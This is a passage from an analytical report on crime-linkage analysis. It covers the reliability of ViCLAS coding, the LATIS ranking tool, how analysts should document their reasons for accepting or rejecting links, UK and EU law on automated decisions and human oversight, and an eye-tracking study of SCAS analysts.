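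*The Violent Crime Linkage Analysis System* (Snook, Luther and colleagues, 2012) reports the ten-officer experiment described earlier, in which agreement averaged 31%. The researchers used a real case file, with a 29-page interview with the victim, and calculated agreement for 106 items in the ViCLAS booklet. Only 11 items reached 80%, the usual minimum for research data. Several of those, such as the offender's gender and hair colour, are of little use for linking crimes. Agreement was below 25% on the sexual acts, whether the offender had targeted the victim, and the type of trick he used.

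The only kappa in that study, an average of 0.95, measures how consistently the researchers entered the completed booklets into their data. It doesn't measure agreement between officers, but it makes the researchers' data entry an unlikely cause of the low figures.

In Snook and colleagues' study, agreement on weapons averaged 2%, whereas in Martineau and Corey's it exceeded 80% for both cases. Such a large difference suggests that agreement depends heavily on the case file, and Snook and colleagues tested only one. Seven of their ten officers had not completed a ViCLAS booklet in the past year, and six had never been trained in it. In a doctoral thesis, *The practice of crime linkage*, Davies (2018) found that coding in Belgium was more uniform than in the earlier studies but could still improve.

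Poor coding matters less once an analyst has opened the case file, because the analyst can then read what the victim said. But it can keep the analyst from finding the right file, so people may miss some links because of the database rather than poor judgement. Davies, Imre and Woodhams (2021), in *The utility of the Violent Crime Linkage Analysis System*, returned to the assumptions from the 2012 review and still called for an evaluation of ViCLAS.

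### What happened to 78 suggested links

Batinic (2022), in *Linkage Behaviours and Outcomes for Serial Sexual Offenders*, followed up real suggestions by trained ViCLAS analysts in Ontario. The sample contained 78 possible links involving 57 known offenders, from series that analysts had created between 2016 and 2020. By the time of writing, police had confirmed 4 of the links and ruled out 9. Of the rest, 63 were still open, investigators had asked for more time on one, and the outcome of one was unknown.

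On these numbers, the analysts' precision could be anywhere from 5%, if every unresolved link was false, to 88%, if every one was true. Of the 13 links that police could settle, 4 (31%) were correct, but there is no reason to think these 13 were typical of the rest. Many of the others stayed open because the victim no longer wanted to take part or because too little evidence was left to investigate.

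The study also can't show how many links the analysts missed. Every series in the sample contained at least one suggested link, so the sample excluded any series that nobody had noticed.

Analysts cited the offender's description in 95% of the links, his sexual behaviour in 94%, the location or crime scene in 94% and his approach to the victim in 83%. They cited timing in only 26%. Two of LATIS's five features are elapsed time and time of day, and none is the offender's description. This difference is a good reason to expect that an analyst and the tool could do better together than either could alone, although descriptions can be wrong.

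Analysts may find it hard to learn when to trust such evidence over the ranking, because they often don't find out whether they were right. Batinic reports that UK analysts who use ViCLAS told Davies they lacked feedback on the outcomes of their links. In Ontario, police must report back on every suggested link, but their reports on most of the links in this sample were inconclusive.

### From burglary booklets to specialist analysts

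The burglary experiment probably underestimates how well specialists link crimes. A SCAS analyst can read a whole case file, including what the offender said and did, and can usually see when the crime happened. The booklets contained no dates or times, and more than half of the professionals said this information would have made them more accurate. Paying close attention to behaviour mostly distracted the burglary participants, but it helps analysts working on sexual offences, where behaviour is a much better guide.

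The comparison also favoured the model in other ways. Researchers had built it on burglaries from the same area, though not on the 38 pairs in the booklet. The professionals came from the United States, the UK and Canada and had to judge crimes in an unfamiliar city. Only 14 of the 29 who gave their background were crime analysts. The police officers seem to have lowered the group's score the most, but the subgroups were too small to test this properly.

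The size of the model's lead is also less certain than it looks. Bennell and colleagues report a standard error of 0.02 for the model's AUC, which is too small for a test with only eight linked pairs. A standard formula gives about 0.08, so its AUC on a new set of pairs could plausibly be anywhere from 0.70 to nearly 1.

In other respects the booklets were much easier than real work. Someone had already picked the pairs, and the participants knew that a fifth of them were linked. A SCAS analyst has to find the candidates among tens of thousands of cases, and nobody knows how many true links there are. If people claim too many links even when told the base rate, it would be unwise to assume that analysts who have to guess it allow for it correctly. Specialists may have learned from experience that most similar-looking crimes are unrelated, but no one seems to have tested this.

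The experiment is therefore decent evidence that police experience alone doesn't teach people which cues to trust, but poor evidence of how accurate SCAS analysts are. It probably applies better to analysts in local forces who link burglaries and car crimes. The University of Leicester's *Tackling prolific serial offenders through crime linkage* (2024) describes a chronic lack of linkage training outside specialist units such as SCAS. An untrained analyst working on burglaries like those in the booklet would probably do better by following a simple distance ranking. We don't know whether the same advice would help or harm a specialist working from a rape case file, because there is no measured baseline for that work.

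## What must the analyst decide and write down?

The developers of these tools leave the decision to analysts, however accurate analysts turn out to be, and want them to write down their reasons. Zhan and colleagues state this safeguard in three ways, with slightly different requirements, in the ethics and impact statements of their paper on the Siamese network.

In the ethics statement, the researchers set four conditions for operational use. One is that the ranked list should support an investigator's decision, not replace it, "with analysts required to document their reasoning". The others are regular bias checks, openness about the tool's limits, and retraining. In the impact statement, the researchers propose a "documented rationale for investigative decisions" as a remedy for over-reliance, and later write that analysts must complete detailed reports on their "reasoning for including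 or excluding potentially linked cases".

Only the last wording covers exclusions. An analyst could satisfy the other two by explaining the one link they reported, without mentioning the 19 other crimes on the screen. If one of those was a true link, nobody could find out later why the analyst passed over it.

Even the last wording is unclear about which cases count as "potentially linked". The task is impossible if every crime on the list counts, because the list can cover the whole database. If the term covers only crimes the analyst seriously considered, the safeguard misses most omission errors, because those errors involve crimes the analyst never opened.

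### Existing practice or a recommendation?

The line about detailed reports seems to describe what SCAS already does, and one of the paper's authors, Sarah Galambos, works there. Public documents confirm only part of it. The National Crime Agency says the analyst's report to the investigating officer includes justifications for highlighting an offence or a person, but doesn't mention reasons for leaving anything out. SCAS may well keep those in its internal files.

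No public document specifies:

- whether analysts must give a reason for every row, every file they open, or only every link they report
- whether they write anything down before they see the scores
- whether they record a candidate's score and rank
- where SCAS keeps the record, for how long, and who checks it

Woodhams and colleagues describe the LATIS screen in detail but don't mention a box for written reasons. In the study's ethics section, they leave the final decision to analysts without mentioning documentation. So written reasons for exclusions are best treated as the researchers' recommendation, which SCAS may or may not already follow.

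The College of Policing's *Intelligence management authorised professional practice* (2025) sets out how police analysts of all kinds should test explanations, express their confidence and keep an audit trail. It isn't specific to SCAS or to ranked lists, but much of it is easy to apply to both. The national analysts' group now responsible for the guidance is reviewing it.

### The decisions, in order

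The final report might not show whether an analyst interpreted the index offence before or after seeing the ranked list. The College of Policing recommends version control partly to record what an analyst knew at any given point. For LATIS, that could mean saving a dated interpretation of the index offence before opening the list.

The analyst must first decide which case files to read, because they can't judge a link from a row of coloured cells. They can go strictly by rank, or they can open the eighth crime before the first because the eighth scores highly on behaviour and the first is only nearby. The record should distinguish the files the analyst read from the rows they only looked at.

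The analyst must decide which suggested crimes to reject and write down why. Some reasons are conclusive, such as proof that the man convicted of the candidate crime was in prison on the date of the index offence. "Different behaviour" is a much weaker reason, since the same offender may behave differently from one crime to the next. If the analyst rejected a crime mainly because its score was low, they should say so in the record.

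**When to stop.** Eye tracking in the LATIS study showed that analysts stopped looking at the scores partway down the list. They might stop after a fixed number of rows, below a certain score, or once they have found a convincing link. The last rule is risky because a series can contain more than two crimes. Stopping is also the easiest decision to leave out of a record because it requires no action.

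The analyst must decide what to report and how confidently. UK intelligence analysts have a standard scale for this, the probability yardstick. "Realistic possibility" means roughly 40% to just under 50%, "likely" means 55% to 75%, and "highly likely" means 80% to 90%. These words should express the analyst's own judgement. A score of 0.74 from the tool should not be reported as "likely" just because it falls in that range, since nobody has published evidence that the scores are calibrated.

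The yardstick's terms can also mislead when a lead is weak. The nearest term for a lead with a 9% chance of being right is "highly unlikely", which a detective could easily read as advice to ignore it. The analyst therefore needs to write down both how probable the link is and whether it is worth checking.

The choice of words can matter well beyond the first investigation. In a fact sheet, the National Crime Agency (2020) describes a case in which SCAS found a similar unsolved offence and DNA then confirmed the link. The agency also notes that SCAS can identify possible further offences to inform parole decisions. In those cases, there may be no DNA to test the link. In its description of the unit, the agency adds that the database can provide statistical support for prosecutions.

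### What makes a record checkable

A record is checkable if another analyst can reconstruct what the first one saw and test the conclusion against the case files.

The written record starts with the version of the tool and a saved copy of the list. Retraining, new cases and corrected coding can all change the order, so the same search may produce a different list a year later. The copy should include any errors on the screen, such as the faulty radar plot in the LATIS study, because a reviewer looking at a repaired plot might not understand why the analyst reached their conclusion.

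The candidate's score and rank also belong in the record, because they show whether the analyst went along with the list or against it.

The analyst must next record evidence from outside the tool, such as the victim's account, CCTV or a custody record. The behavioural matrix is a weaker check and doesn't really qualify, because it relies on the same coding as the model. If an indexer wrongly coded a false name as present, the mistake could raise the score and then appear in the matrix as confirmation.

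The last two items are the evidence against the link and the best alternative explanation. For these the College recommends a technique called analysis of competing hypotheses:

1. The analyst writes the possible explanations along the top of a table and the evidence down the side. Evidence can include the absence of something the analyst would expect to find.
2. For each cell, the analyst asks: "If this hypothesis were true, how likely would this evidence be?"
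3. The analyst scores the answers and removes any evidence that fits every explanation equally well.
4. The analyst adds up the scores and asks whether the leading explanation would survive if a key piece of evidence were wrong.

This is close to Porter's method without the exact numbers. Evidence that is equally likely whether one offender or two committed the crimes has a Bayes factor of 1, so removing it changes nothing. However, the table leaves out the base rate, so the evidence in it can favour "same offender" even when that is the less probable explanation. The analyst has to account for the base rate separately. The analyst also should not treat a blank in the database as evidence that a behaviour was absent.

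Software could save the version, list, score and rank automatically. For the study, LATIS temporarily logged which crimes analysts compared, how often they opened the matrix and how long it stayed open. A permanent log would be useful, but it couldn't replace written reasons. One analyst had the matrix open for a total of 129 minutes in a session, although sessions typically lasted 75 to 120 minutes. The window was probably open in the background for much of that time, so the log can't show how long the analyst read it.

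### How analysts build an argument

Groenewald (2023), in *Reasoning in Criminal Intelligence Analysis through an Argumentation Theory-Based Framework*, studied nine experienced analysts from West Midlands Police and the Belgian police. They kept track of their reasoning with pen and paper, including a day-book. Groenewald argues that official guidance helps analysts present their reasons in a final report but not capture them during the analysis. This is slightly too harsh on the current College guide, which gives advice on version control and competing hypotheses. But neither of those is a running note of why an analyst dropped a candidate and returned to it later the same day.

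The thesis also draws on a distinction from argumentation theory that suits crime linkage well. In a *linked* argument, the reasons support the conclusion only when taken together. In a *convergent* argument, each reason gives some support by itself. (The word "linked" has nothing to do with linked crimes here.)

A record that lists shared behaviours but not how rare they are leaves out distinctiveness. For example, the fact that both men gave a false name shows very little about whether the crimes are linked unless few offenders do this.

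Convergent arguments can also go wrong by counting one reason twice. An analyst might write, "The score is high, the behaviour is similar and the crimes were close together." This gives two reasons for a link, not three, because the model already used behaviour and distance to calculate the score.

Groenewald turned these ideas into building blocks for software and tried a simple mock-up with eight analysts on a simulated robbery case based on real, anonymised data. The analysts reported that it helped them form their rationale and understand how confident they were. This is encouraging, but it rests on the opinions of eight people, and the questionnaire didn't measure whether their conclusions were more accurate or easier for a colleague to check.

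### Two records of one suggestion

The following example is invented. On 3 October 2026, a man stops a woman on a canal path, tells her that a car has hit his dog, asks the way to a vet, and then attacks her. LATIS ranks an attack from 29 August third, with a score of 0.74. One analyst writes:

> This suggested link ranked 3rd of 20, with a score of 0.74. The MOs are very similar, and the offences took place close together (2 km) and five weeks apart. I assess them as likely to be linked.

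The facts in this note are correct, but they were all on the screen, so the analyst could have written it without opening the case file. Even "likely" may just be the score put into words.

Another analyst's record looks like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Before the list | Interpretation saved at 09.10. Most distinctive behaviour: the story about the injured dog. |
| Tool and list | Model version 7, run at 09.40, copy saved. Candidate ranked 3rd, score 0.74. |
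| Evidence from outside the tool | Both victims' statements contain the dog story, which ViCLAS does not code. I read 31 other local cases in which the offender asked for directions. None contained it. |
| Evidence against | The August victim put his age at about 25, the October victim in his forties. The August attack happened in poor light. |
| Alternative explanation | Two men. A police appeal on 12 September described the dog story, so the October offender could have copied it. |
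| Other candidates | Read the files for ranks 1 to 8. Rejected rank 1: the convicted man was in prison on 3 October. Rejected ranks 2 and 4 to 8: reasons saved with the list. Looked at ranks 9 to 20 on screen only and stopped there for lack of time. |
| Conclusion | Realistic possibility, on my own judgement. Worth checking: ask the force to compare CCTV from both dates. |

The request for directions does little to separate the competing hypotheses, because many unrelated offenders ask for directions. Two men would be very unlikely to invent the same dog story independently, but the match would be much less surprising if the second had read the appeal. A reviewer might think the appeal weakens the link so much that "unlikely" would be a better description, or might be uneasy about the twelve unread files. The short note would let them challenge only the score.

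The longer record does not prove that the analyst thought independently. The analyst might have seen the 0.74, decided that the crimes were linked and then looked for supporting evidence. The interpretation saved at 09.10 is slight evidence of independent thinking, because it shows that the analyst had picked out the dog story before seeing any ranking. Whether having to write reasons changes people's decisions is a separate question that needs experiments.

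### Who is the record for?

A written rationale has at least three uses, and they don't all call for the same document.

Notes that help the analyst think need to be quick and tentative, and it should be fine for them to be wrong. Groenewald cites William Wong and colleagues, who argue that this loose, playful stage of thinking needs different tools from the later stage of critical checking and formal argument. Requiring a long form for every passing idea would probably discourage analysts from having such ideas.

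For later review, the record has to show what the analyst knew at the time, without improvements made after the answer was known. The College suggests that a colleague review the finished product and that analysts find out afterwards whether their inferences were correct. But a colleague who sees only the final report can't notice a good candidate that the analyst left out, so the colleague also needs the saved list and the reasons for rejection.

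The defence may also need the record if a case reaches court, especially the evidence against the link. The College notes that disclosure rules apply to results analysis, a kind of police review, if it takes place before a trial or appeal. The next section covers what the law requires for linkage work. Analysts who expect a defence barrister to read their notes may check their reasoning more carefully, or they may write down fewer doubts. Keeping working notes separate from the final rationale would make both easier to use, as long as the notes are not destroyed.

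### How much is worth writing?

Full records take time that SCAS could spend on other cases, which may also contain links. *‘Immediate action’ needed to address backlogs in serious crime analysis* (Police Professional, 2017) reported an inspectorate's finding that nearly 8,000 cases were waiting for input at SCAS, up from 6,000 in 2011. The backlog may be very different now, but time spent on records is still time taken from other cases.

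The time needed to record reasons depends heavily on the level of detail required. At about 500 reports a year, with one list of 20 crimes for each, SCAS analysts would have 10,000 rows to deal with. Choosing a reason from a short menu, at 30 seconds a row, would take the whole unit about 83 hours a year. Writing a full rationale, at 20 minutes a row, would take more than 3,300 hours, or roughly the work of two full-time analysts. Both times per row are guesses, and neither includes reading the files. The College warns that analysis of competing hypotheses can be very labour-intensive for long-standing problems.

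The sensible compromise is for the analyst to write a full rationale for each link they reported or nearly reported, and a single line for any other file they read and rejected. For rows they only looked at, a mark would be enough. One analyst in the LATIS study asked for a way to grey out entries already considered, to keep their place when switching between screens. A button for this could also record the time and a short reason.

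In a database of 37,000 cases, an analyst who stops after row 20 of the ranked list leaves almost 37,000 crimes that no person has considered in that search. Recording them as the analyst's exclusions would be misleading, because the model excluded them by ranking them low. The record should state where the analyst stopped and why. It should also include any searches the analyst made by hand, since a quick search of ViCLAS for a rare behaviour may be the only human check on those crimes.

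## What do law and police policy require of the human decision?

Most of the record described in the previous section is good practice, not a legal duty. UK and EU rules call for a person in the process, logs of who used a database, and documents about the tool as a whole. None of the main rules expressly requires an analyst to explain an individual link, although the law on criminal disclosure comes close to requiring it. How far the rules on automated decisions apply depends on whether a suggested link counts as a decision or only a lead.

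### Decision or lead?

Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 governs how UK law-enforcement bodies use personal data. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Part 3's sections on automated decisions. They now cover "significant" decisions, meaning those with an adverse legal effect on the person concerned or an adverse effect of similar weight, but they don't define "decision" itself.

Several people usually handle a link before it affects anyone. For example, LATIS lists an old, solved crime in row 3, the analyst reports it, and a detective arrests the man convicted of it. The arrest clearly has a legal effect on him and the listing doesn't, but the analyst's report is harder to classify. If a detective can test the link against DNA in a few days, the report is a lead. If the report goes into a parole file and there is no DNA to test the link, it could help keep the man in prison. When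 both crimes are unsolved, the link doesn't yet affect any named person.

The best argument for treating a score as a decision comes from the EU's Court of Justice. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, a bank had refused a person a loan after a German credit agency calculated their score. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, even though the bank formally made the decision. The ruling was about general data protection law, not policing, and it doesn't bind UK courts. But if a court applied the same reasoning to crime linkage, the legal status of a ranked list would depend on how analysts use it, and a score they nearly always follow would look like a decision rather than a lead.

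If the link is only a lead, the rules on automated decisions do not apply. The unit must still follow police policy and the rest of data protection law, keep logs and disclose relevant material. If the link is a significant decision, the unit must also show that a person was meaningfully involved in it.

These rules do little about missed links. Ranking is the step with the least human involvement, and it leaves tens of thousands of crimes below the row where the analyst stops. It would be hard to call that a significant decision about any particular person, so the rules mostly guard against commission errors, in which an analyst accepts a false link.

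### Meaningful human involvement

Section 50A treats a decision as solely automated when it lacks "meaningful human involvement", so having a person click "accept" may not be enough. The only factor the section requires anyone assessing that involvement to consider is how far the decision rests on profiling. Profiling is the automated evaluation of personal aspects such as behaviour or movements. A score based on how, where and when someone offends seems to fit that definition, at least if the police know who the person is. An analyst's involvement is harder to call meaningful the more their conclusion rests on the score.

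Ministers can make regulations stating which kinds of involvement count. There is more advice on the parallel rules outside policing, which are in the UK GDPR, the general data protection law. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's local-government technology office and the law firm Shoosmiths, advises that reviewers must be competent, act in good time and offer "more than a token gesture". A court might well expect the same of the police.

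If nobody was meaningfully involved in a significant decision, the consequences depend on the data:

- **Sensitive data.** The decision is unlawful unless the person explicitly consented to the use of the data or the law requires or authorises the decision. Sensitive data include information about health and sex life, so this rule would probably cover rape files.
- **Other personal data.** The decision is lawful if the police tell the person about it and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. The police can withhold these safeguards where necessary to protect an investigation, but someone must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

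The second rule loosens the earlier law. *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, older guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, set out a ban on solely automated significant decisions unless the law required or authorised them. The new sections came fully into force on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the parallel UK GDPR change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A tool that links burglaries may therefore face fewer legal restrictions than one that links rapes.

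A legal challenge to LATIS would probably be about whether the analyst's involvement was a token gesture, since no one is proposing to run it without an analyst. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, make a useful distinction between weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, people follow the system without consulting readily accessible contrary evidence, while in the strong form they know about the evidence and follow the system anyway.

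In the weak form of over-reliance, an analyst reports the top row without opening the case file. In the strong form, the analyst notices that the two victims described men of very different ages but trusts the high score anyway. A log of opened files could reveal the weak form but not the strong one, because a careful analyst would also have opened the file. Section 50A doesn't require written reasons, but a unit that had to prove meaningful involvement would have little other evidence.

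### Logs and disclosure

Section 62 of the 2018 Act requires law-enforcement bodies to log certain uses of their automated systems, including when someone consults, alters, discloses or combines personal data. The log of a consultation must show the date and time and, as far as possible, who consulted the data. It also had to show the justification for the consultation until the 2025 Act removed that requirement. The justification explained why someone had opened a record, not why they believed crimes were linked, so it was not a written rationale in the sense used here. Still, removing it ended one of the few legal requirements to give a reason at the level of a single record.

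Criminal disclosure law in England and Wales requires more. Under the code of practice to the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996, investigators must keep material that may be relevant to an investigation and record any such information that isn't already on record. This expressly includes negative information, such as the fact that witnesses at the scene saw nothing unusual. Investigators must also follow reasonable lines of inquiry that point away from the suspect. Before trial, the prosecution must disclose material that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining its case or helping the defence.

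Suppose a man is on trial for the index offence, and the analyst had rejected a link to an earlier attack with the same unusual cover story because the DNA from that attack belonged to another man. The defence could argue that this other man committed both crimes, so the analyst's note about the rejected link may matter more to the trial than any link that SCAS reported. A full list of 20 candidates, nearly all unrelated, is much less likely to help anyone. How much of that list a unit must keep or disclose will depend on the case.

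The duty covers relevant information and doesn't prescribe a form for reasoning. An analyst who never considered row 12 of the ranked list has no information about it to record. The College of Policing's wider *Code of Practice on police information and records management* (2023) doesn't require a rationale either. It requires police to create records when they need them for an operational purpose, with enough technical and contextual detail to find and understand them later. That supports saving the ranked list with its date and model version.

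### The police chiefs' Covenant

All members of the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates UK policing, endorsed its *Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Policing* (2023) on 28 September 2023. The covenant's six principles are that AI should be lawful, transparent, explainable, responsible, accountable and robust. Developers and users in policing must give them "due regard". This is weaker than a duty to comply, because a force can consider a principle and still have grounds to depart from it.

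Two of the principles have technical meanings, which Judd and colleagues used to choose between linkage models. An algorithm is explainable if it can show how it reached its output and what the user can conclude from it. It is transparent if outside experts can examine, understand and test it. LATIS shows fairly well how it reached a score, because its coloured cells mark the features that raised it. What the score means is less clear, since an analyst may not know whether 0.74 means a 74% chance. Outside experts would also find LATIS hard to test, because its developers haven't publicly named the algorithm.

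*Guidance for Implementing AI Accountability in Policing* (2025), from CENTRIC, a security research centre at Sheffield Hallam University, summarises the Covenant and states that a human must be the ultimate decision-maker where AI affects the public. It also states that forces need policies and procedures to keep users from accepting AI outputs uncritically. This is close to a rule against over-reliance, but it makes forces responsible for having procedures and does not specify how to detect uncritical acceptance.

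The Covenant's oversight arrangements also do not match the NCA's structure. According to UKAuthority's *Police adviser publishes principles for use of AI*, chief constables and police and crime commissioners are responsible for upholding its principles, with support from their ethics committees. The NCA has neither a chief constable nor a commissioner, and its director general answers to the Home Secretary, so a unit like SCAS would need its own equivalent of this scrutiny.

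No successor seems to have replaced the Covenant. The police's national standards platform lists the NPCC's text as live, and the NPCC's *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* presents it as one of the council's existing tools, along with a Responsible AI Checklist. That centre, PoliceAI, launched in June 2026. In *Predictive policing*, the civil-liberties group Liberty argues that voluntary commitments are failing and says it is still waiting for police chiefs to keep the promise they made in 2023.

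### What the College of Policing adds

College of Policing's *Deciding when to use AI* (2025) describes the College's data ethics guidance as incorporating the Covenant. That guidance is broader than the statute in one respect. Under the College's *Data ethics principles*, a human must make the final decision whenever it risks having an impact on individuals, groups or communities. The impact doesn't have to be legal or significant, so the rule covers a suggested link that leads detectives to visit someone, even if a lawyer would call it only a lead.

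The most relevant advice for analysts, in the College of Policing's *Ongoing monitoring* (2025), is that staff should understand a tool's risks and limits "to avoid over-reliance", use professional judgement about when to follow or depart from it, and be able to explain their decisions when required. An analyst could meet this standard without a written record, by remembering the reasons and giving them months later if a detective asked. Memory is less reliable than a record here, because by then the analyst may know how the case turned out.

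The College leaves the level of human oversight for each tool to force policy. Surrey Police and Sussex Police's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), for example, requires human challenge in all uses of AI and requires staff to understand how an algorithm operates so that they can spot its errors. This standard is demanding for any model, but it would be much easier to meet for logistic regression than for a neural network.

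The most extensive documentation duties apply to adopting a tool. The College of Policing's *Governance* tells forces to document all decisions, the tools they considered, the ethics advice they received, any trade-offs, and key facts about the data and model. The College's *Introduction* (2025) to data-driven technologies adds that a force's policy should identify the roles that act as the human in the loop, where appropriate. A unit could do all of this and still have no record of why an analyst rejected a particular crime on the ranked list.

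### The EU rules

EU law doesn't govern SCAS, but it matters for the police in Belgium, France and Germany who use ViCLAS and might adopt a similar tool.

Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for police, applies through national legislation. It prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless the law authorises the decision and provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. This is close to the UK's old rule. Article 25 still requires logs to make it possible to establish the justification for consulting a record, which UK law no longer does.

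Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand each system's limits, interpret its output correctly and disregard or override it. The system must also enable them to remain aware of "automation bias", which the Act describes as the possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. Article 14 singles out this bias as a particular concern for systems that give people information or recommendations for decisions, as a ranked list does. But people can be aware of a bias and still not resist it, and the article doesn't require evidence that users resist it.

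A police unit using the tool would be a "deployer" under Article 26. It would have to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. As a public body, the unit would also have to assess the tool's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

These duties apply only to high-risk systems, and the Act's law-enforcement list doesn't name crime linkage. The European Commission's 2021 proposal included "crime analytics", which meant searching large data sets for unknown patterns or hidden relationships. This category would easily have covered a linkage tool, but the legislators removed it. The final list still includes profiling people in the course of detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime.

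A tool that compares the index offence with crimes by known offenders is probably high-risk under the Act, because it uses those offenders' behaviour and movements to assess whether they may have committed another crime. A developer could argue that the tool compares crimes rather than people, which is more convincing for a database of unsolved crimes by unknown offenders. The Act exempts some tools that only prepare for a human assessment, but not if they profile people.

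The Act as adopted set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them for listed uses such as law enforcement until 2 December 2027 at the latest. A force that wants to rely on the later date should check that the amendment took effect before August 2026. The original text also gives public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

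### Which rules require reasons for a link?

| Instrument | Written reasons for a single link? | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Data Protection Act 2018, sections 50A–50D | No | Meaningful human involvement in significant decisions, or safeguards |
| Section 62 of the same Act | No | Logs of who consulted which data, and when |
| 1996 disclosure law and its code | Not expressly, but relevant findings need a record, including negative ones | Recording, keeping and disclosing relevant material |
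| NPCC Covenant | No | Due regard to six principles |
| College of Policing guidance | No, but staff must be able to explain decisions when required | A human final decision, and documents about adopting the tool |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Articles 11 and 25 | No, only a justification for consulting a record | Human intervention and logs |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, if the tool is high-risk | No | Oversight by competent people, and automatic logs |

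Article 86 of the AI Act is the closest provision to a right to reasons. Someone seriously affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right arises only after the decision, and exceptions in other laws may limit it in criminal investigations. A victim whose case an analyst never linked may also have no decision to ask about.

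### Ben Green's objection

Nearly all of these rules assume that a person can catch the tool's mistakes. Ben Green challenged that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a review of 41 policies. He argued that the evidence suggests people can't reliably do the oversight the policies expect. As a result, he argued, the policies legitimise faulty or controversial tools by giving governments and suppliers a false sense of security. When something goes wrong, the blame can then fall on the front-line user, who had little control over the tool.

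Green would instead make the agency responsible for justifying any use of the algorithm and for showing evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could review that justification before the agency adopted the tool. For LATIS, "the analyst decides" would no longer count as a safeguard until someone had shown that analysts catch enough of its errors.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that, besides correcting errors, a human can justify a decision, take responsibility for it or protect the dignity of those affected. A SCAS analyst who explains a link to a detective is useful in this way even if the analyst's judgement never improves on the ranking. This doesn't defeat Green's argument, because a human whose job is to take responsibility shouldn't be presented as a check on accuracy. The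 rules should therefore state which job the human is there to do.

Johann Laux, another legal scholar, accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have poor incentives. He proposes building distrust of them into institutions, for example by requiring overseers to decide collectively and justify their decisions. For crime linkage, this could mean having a second analyst review a sample of rejected candidates. That would take time, but it responds to Green more directly than telling the first analyst to be careful.

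Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that human oversight depends on assumptions that don't hold for general-purpose AI, such as large language models. They call for police to pause operational use of such AI until there is adequate evidence. They consider narrow tools easier to govern because developers can measure a bounded output against known answers and state where the human's responsibility begins. LATIS is a narrow tool, so their argument counts somewhat in its favour. But the known answers in crime linkage come mostly from solved cases, and measuring a model's errors doesn't show that an analyst will notice them.

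Green's worry about blame also seems justified. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that errors caused by an unreasonable workload shouldn't count as automation bias, because the operator had no fair chance to check. If a unit gives an analyst 20 candidates and time to read three files, 17 files go unread because of how the unit organises the work. A policy that makes the analyst the final decision-maker could hide this by making every missed link look like the analyst's mistake.

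The objection is weaker for false links than for missed ones, because a detective can still test a link that the analyst reports.

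## Do crime-linkage analysts defer to the ranking?

Nobody has measured how often crime-linkage analysts follow a ranking that is wrong. The closest evidence is the July 2026 study of LATIS by Woodhams and colleagues, who believe it is the first to evaluate an AI linkage tool with working analysts and real crime series. They recorded where six analysts looked and what they clicked. The analysts clearly did more than copy the list. But the paper doesn't report which crimes they judged to be linked, so readers can't tell whether they rejected the tool's mistakes.

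### Six analysts and three real series

The six volunteers were three analysts and three senior analysts from SCAS. They first attended an online workshop on how the tool worked and received written instructions. Each then worked through up to three series at the unit's secure site, one per session and no more than one session a day. Four completed all three sessions and two completed only the first two, for a total of 16 sessions. Everyone took the series in the same order.

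Neither the analysts nor the researchers in the room knew that each 20-row list contained at least one true link, and the team chose series that the analysts hadn't worked on. These precautions were sensible because an analyst who knew that the list contained a true link would have searched it differently.

The researchers collected four kinds of data:

- An eye tracker recorded where the analyst was looking on the LATIS screen, 1,000 times a second.
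- LATIS temporarily logged how analysts used the behavioural matrix.
- Two researchers sat in on the sessions and took notes.
- After each session, the analysts answered items from three standard questionnaires about usability and satisfaction, none of which measures reliance.

Analysts could also use their other databases, as they would in normal work. The eye tracker didn't cover those screens, so it couldn't record which case files they read or for how long.

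### Where the analysts looked

The analysts looked most often at the case reference numbers, which they need to find a crime in other databases. The observers also saw them moving freely between LATIS and their usual sources. These observations are the study's best evidence against blind copying, but they are indirect. An analyst also needs the reference number to record a link, and a long number takes more looks to read than a coloured cell. The eye-tracking results don't show how many files the analysts opened, or whether those files were all near the top of the list.

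Geographical proximity and MO similarity came next. (The paper ranks proximity second in the combined results but MO similarity second in every individual session. These rankings can't both be right, but the difference was small.) Woodhams and colleagues note that these two features also contribute most to the score and take this as a sign that the display suits how analysts naturally work.

That may be true, since analysts have long used both. But LATIS colours features more strongly when they contributed more to the score, and one analyst said the colour drew their attention to key information. The display may therefore have led analysts to look at the features the model weighted most. Looking at a strongly coloured cell is also not an independent check on the model, because the colour is part of the model's output.

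In every session, every analyst stopped reading the scores partway down the list but kept looking at the proximity and MO columns further down. This is partly why the researchers say that analysts used the predictions "selectively". The researchers don't report the row at which analysts stopped.

One possible explanation is that analysts judged the lower rows by their features and ignored the scores. Another is that they had already accepted the order. The list runs from high to low, so an analyst who sees a score of 0.31 in row 9 knows that row 15 scores no higher. The bar lengths also show the order, so a ranking can strongly influence analysts even if they don't look at most of the scores.

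### How often they opened the behavioural matrix

Over the 16 sessions, analysts opened the matrix 279 times. They opened it at least ten times in 12 of the sessions. Woodhams and colleagues treat these openings as checks on the ranking. But the analysts used the matrix very differently:

| Analyst | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 10 openings, 6.1 min | 24 openings, 16.6 min | 29 openings, 21.3 min |
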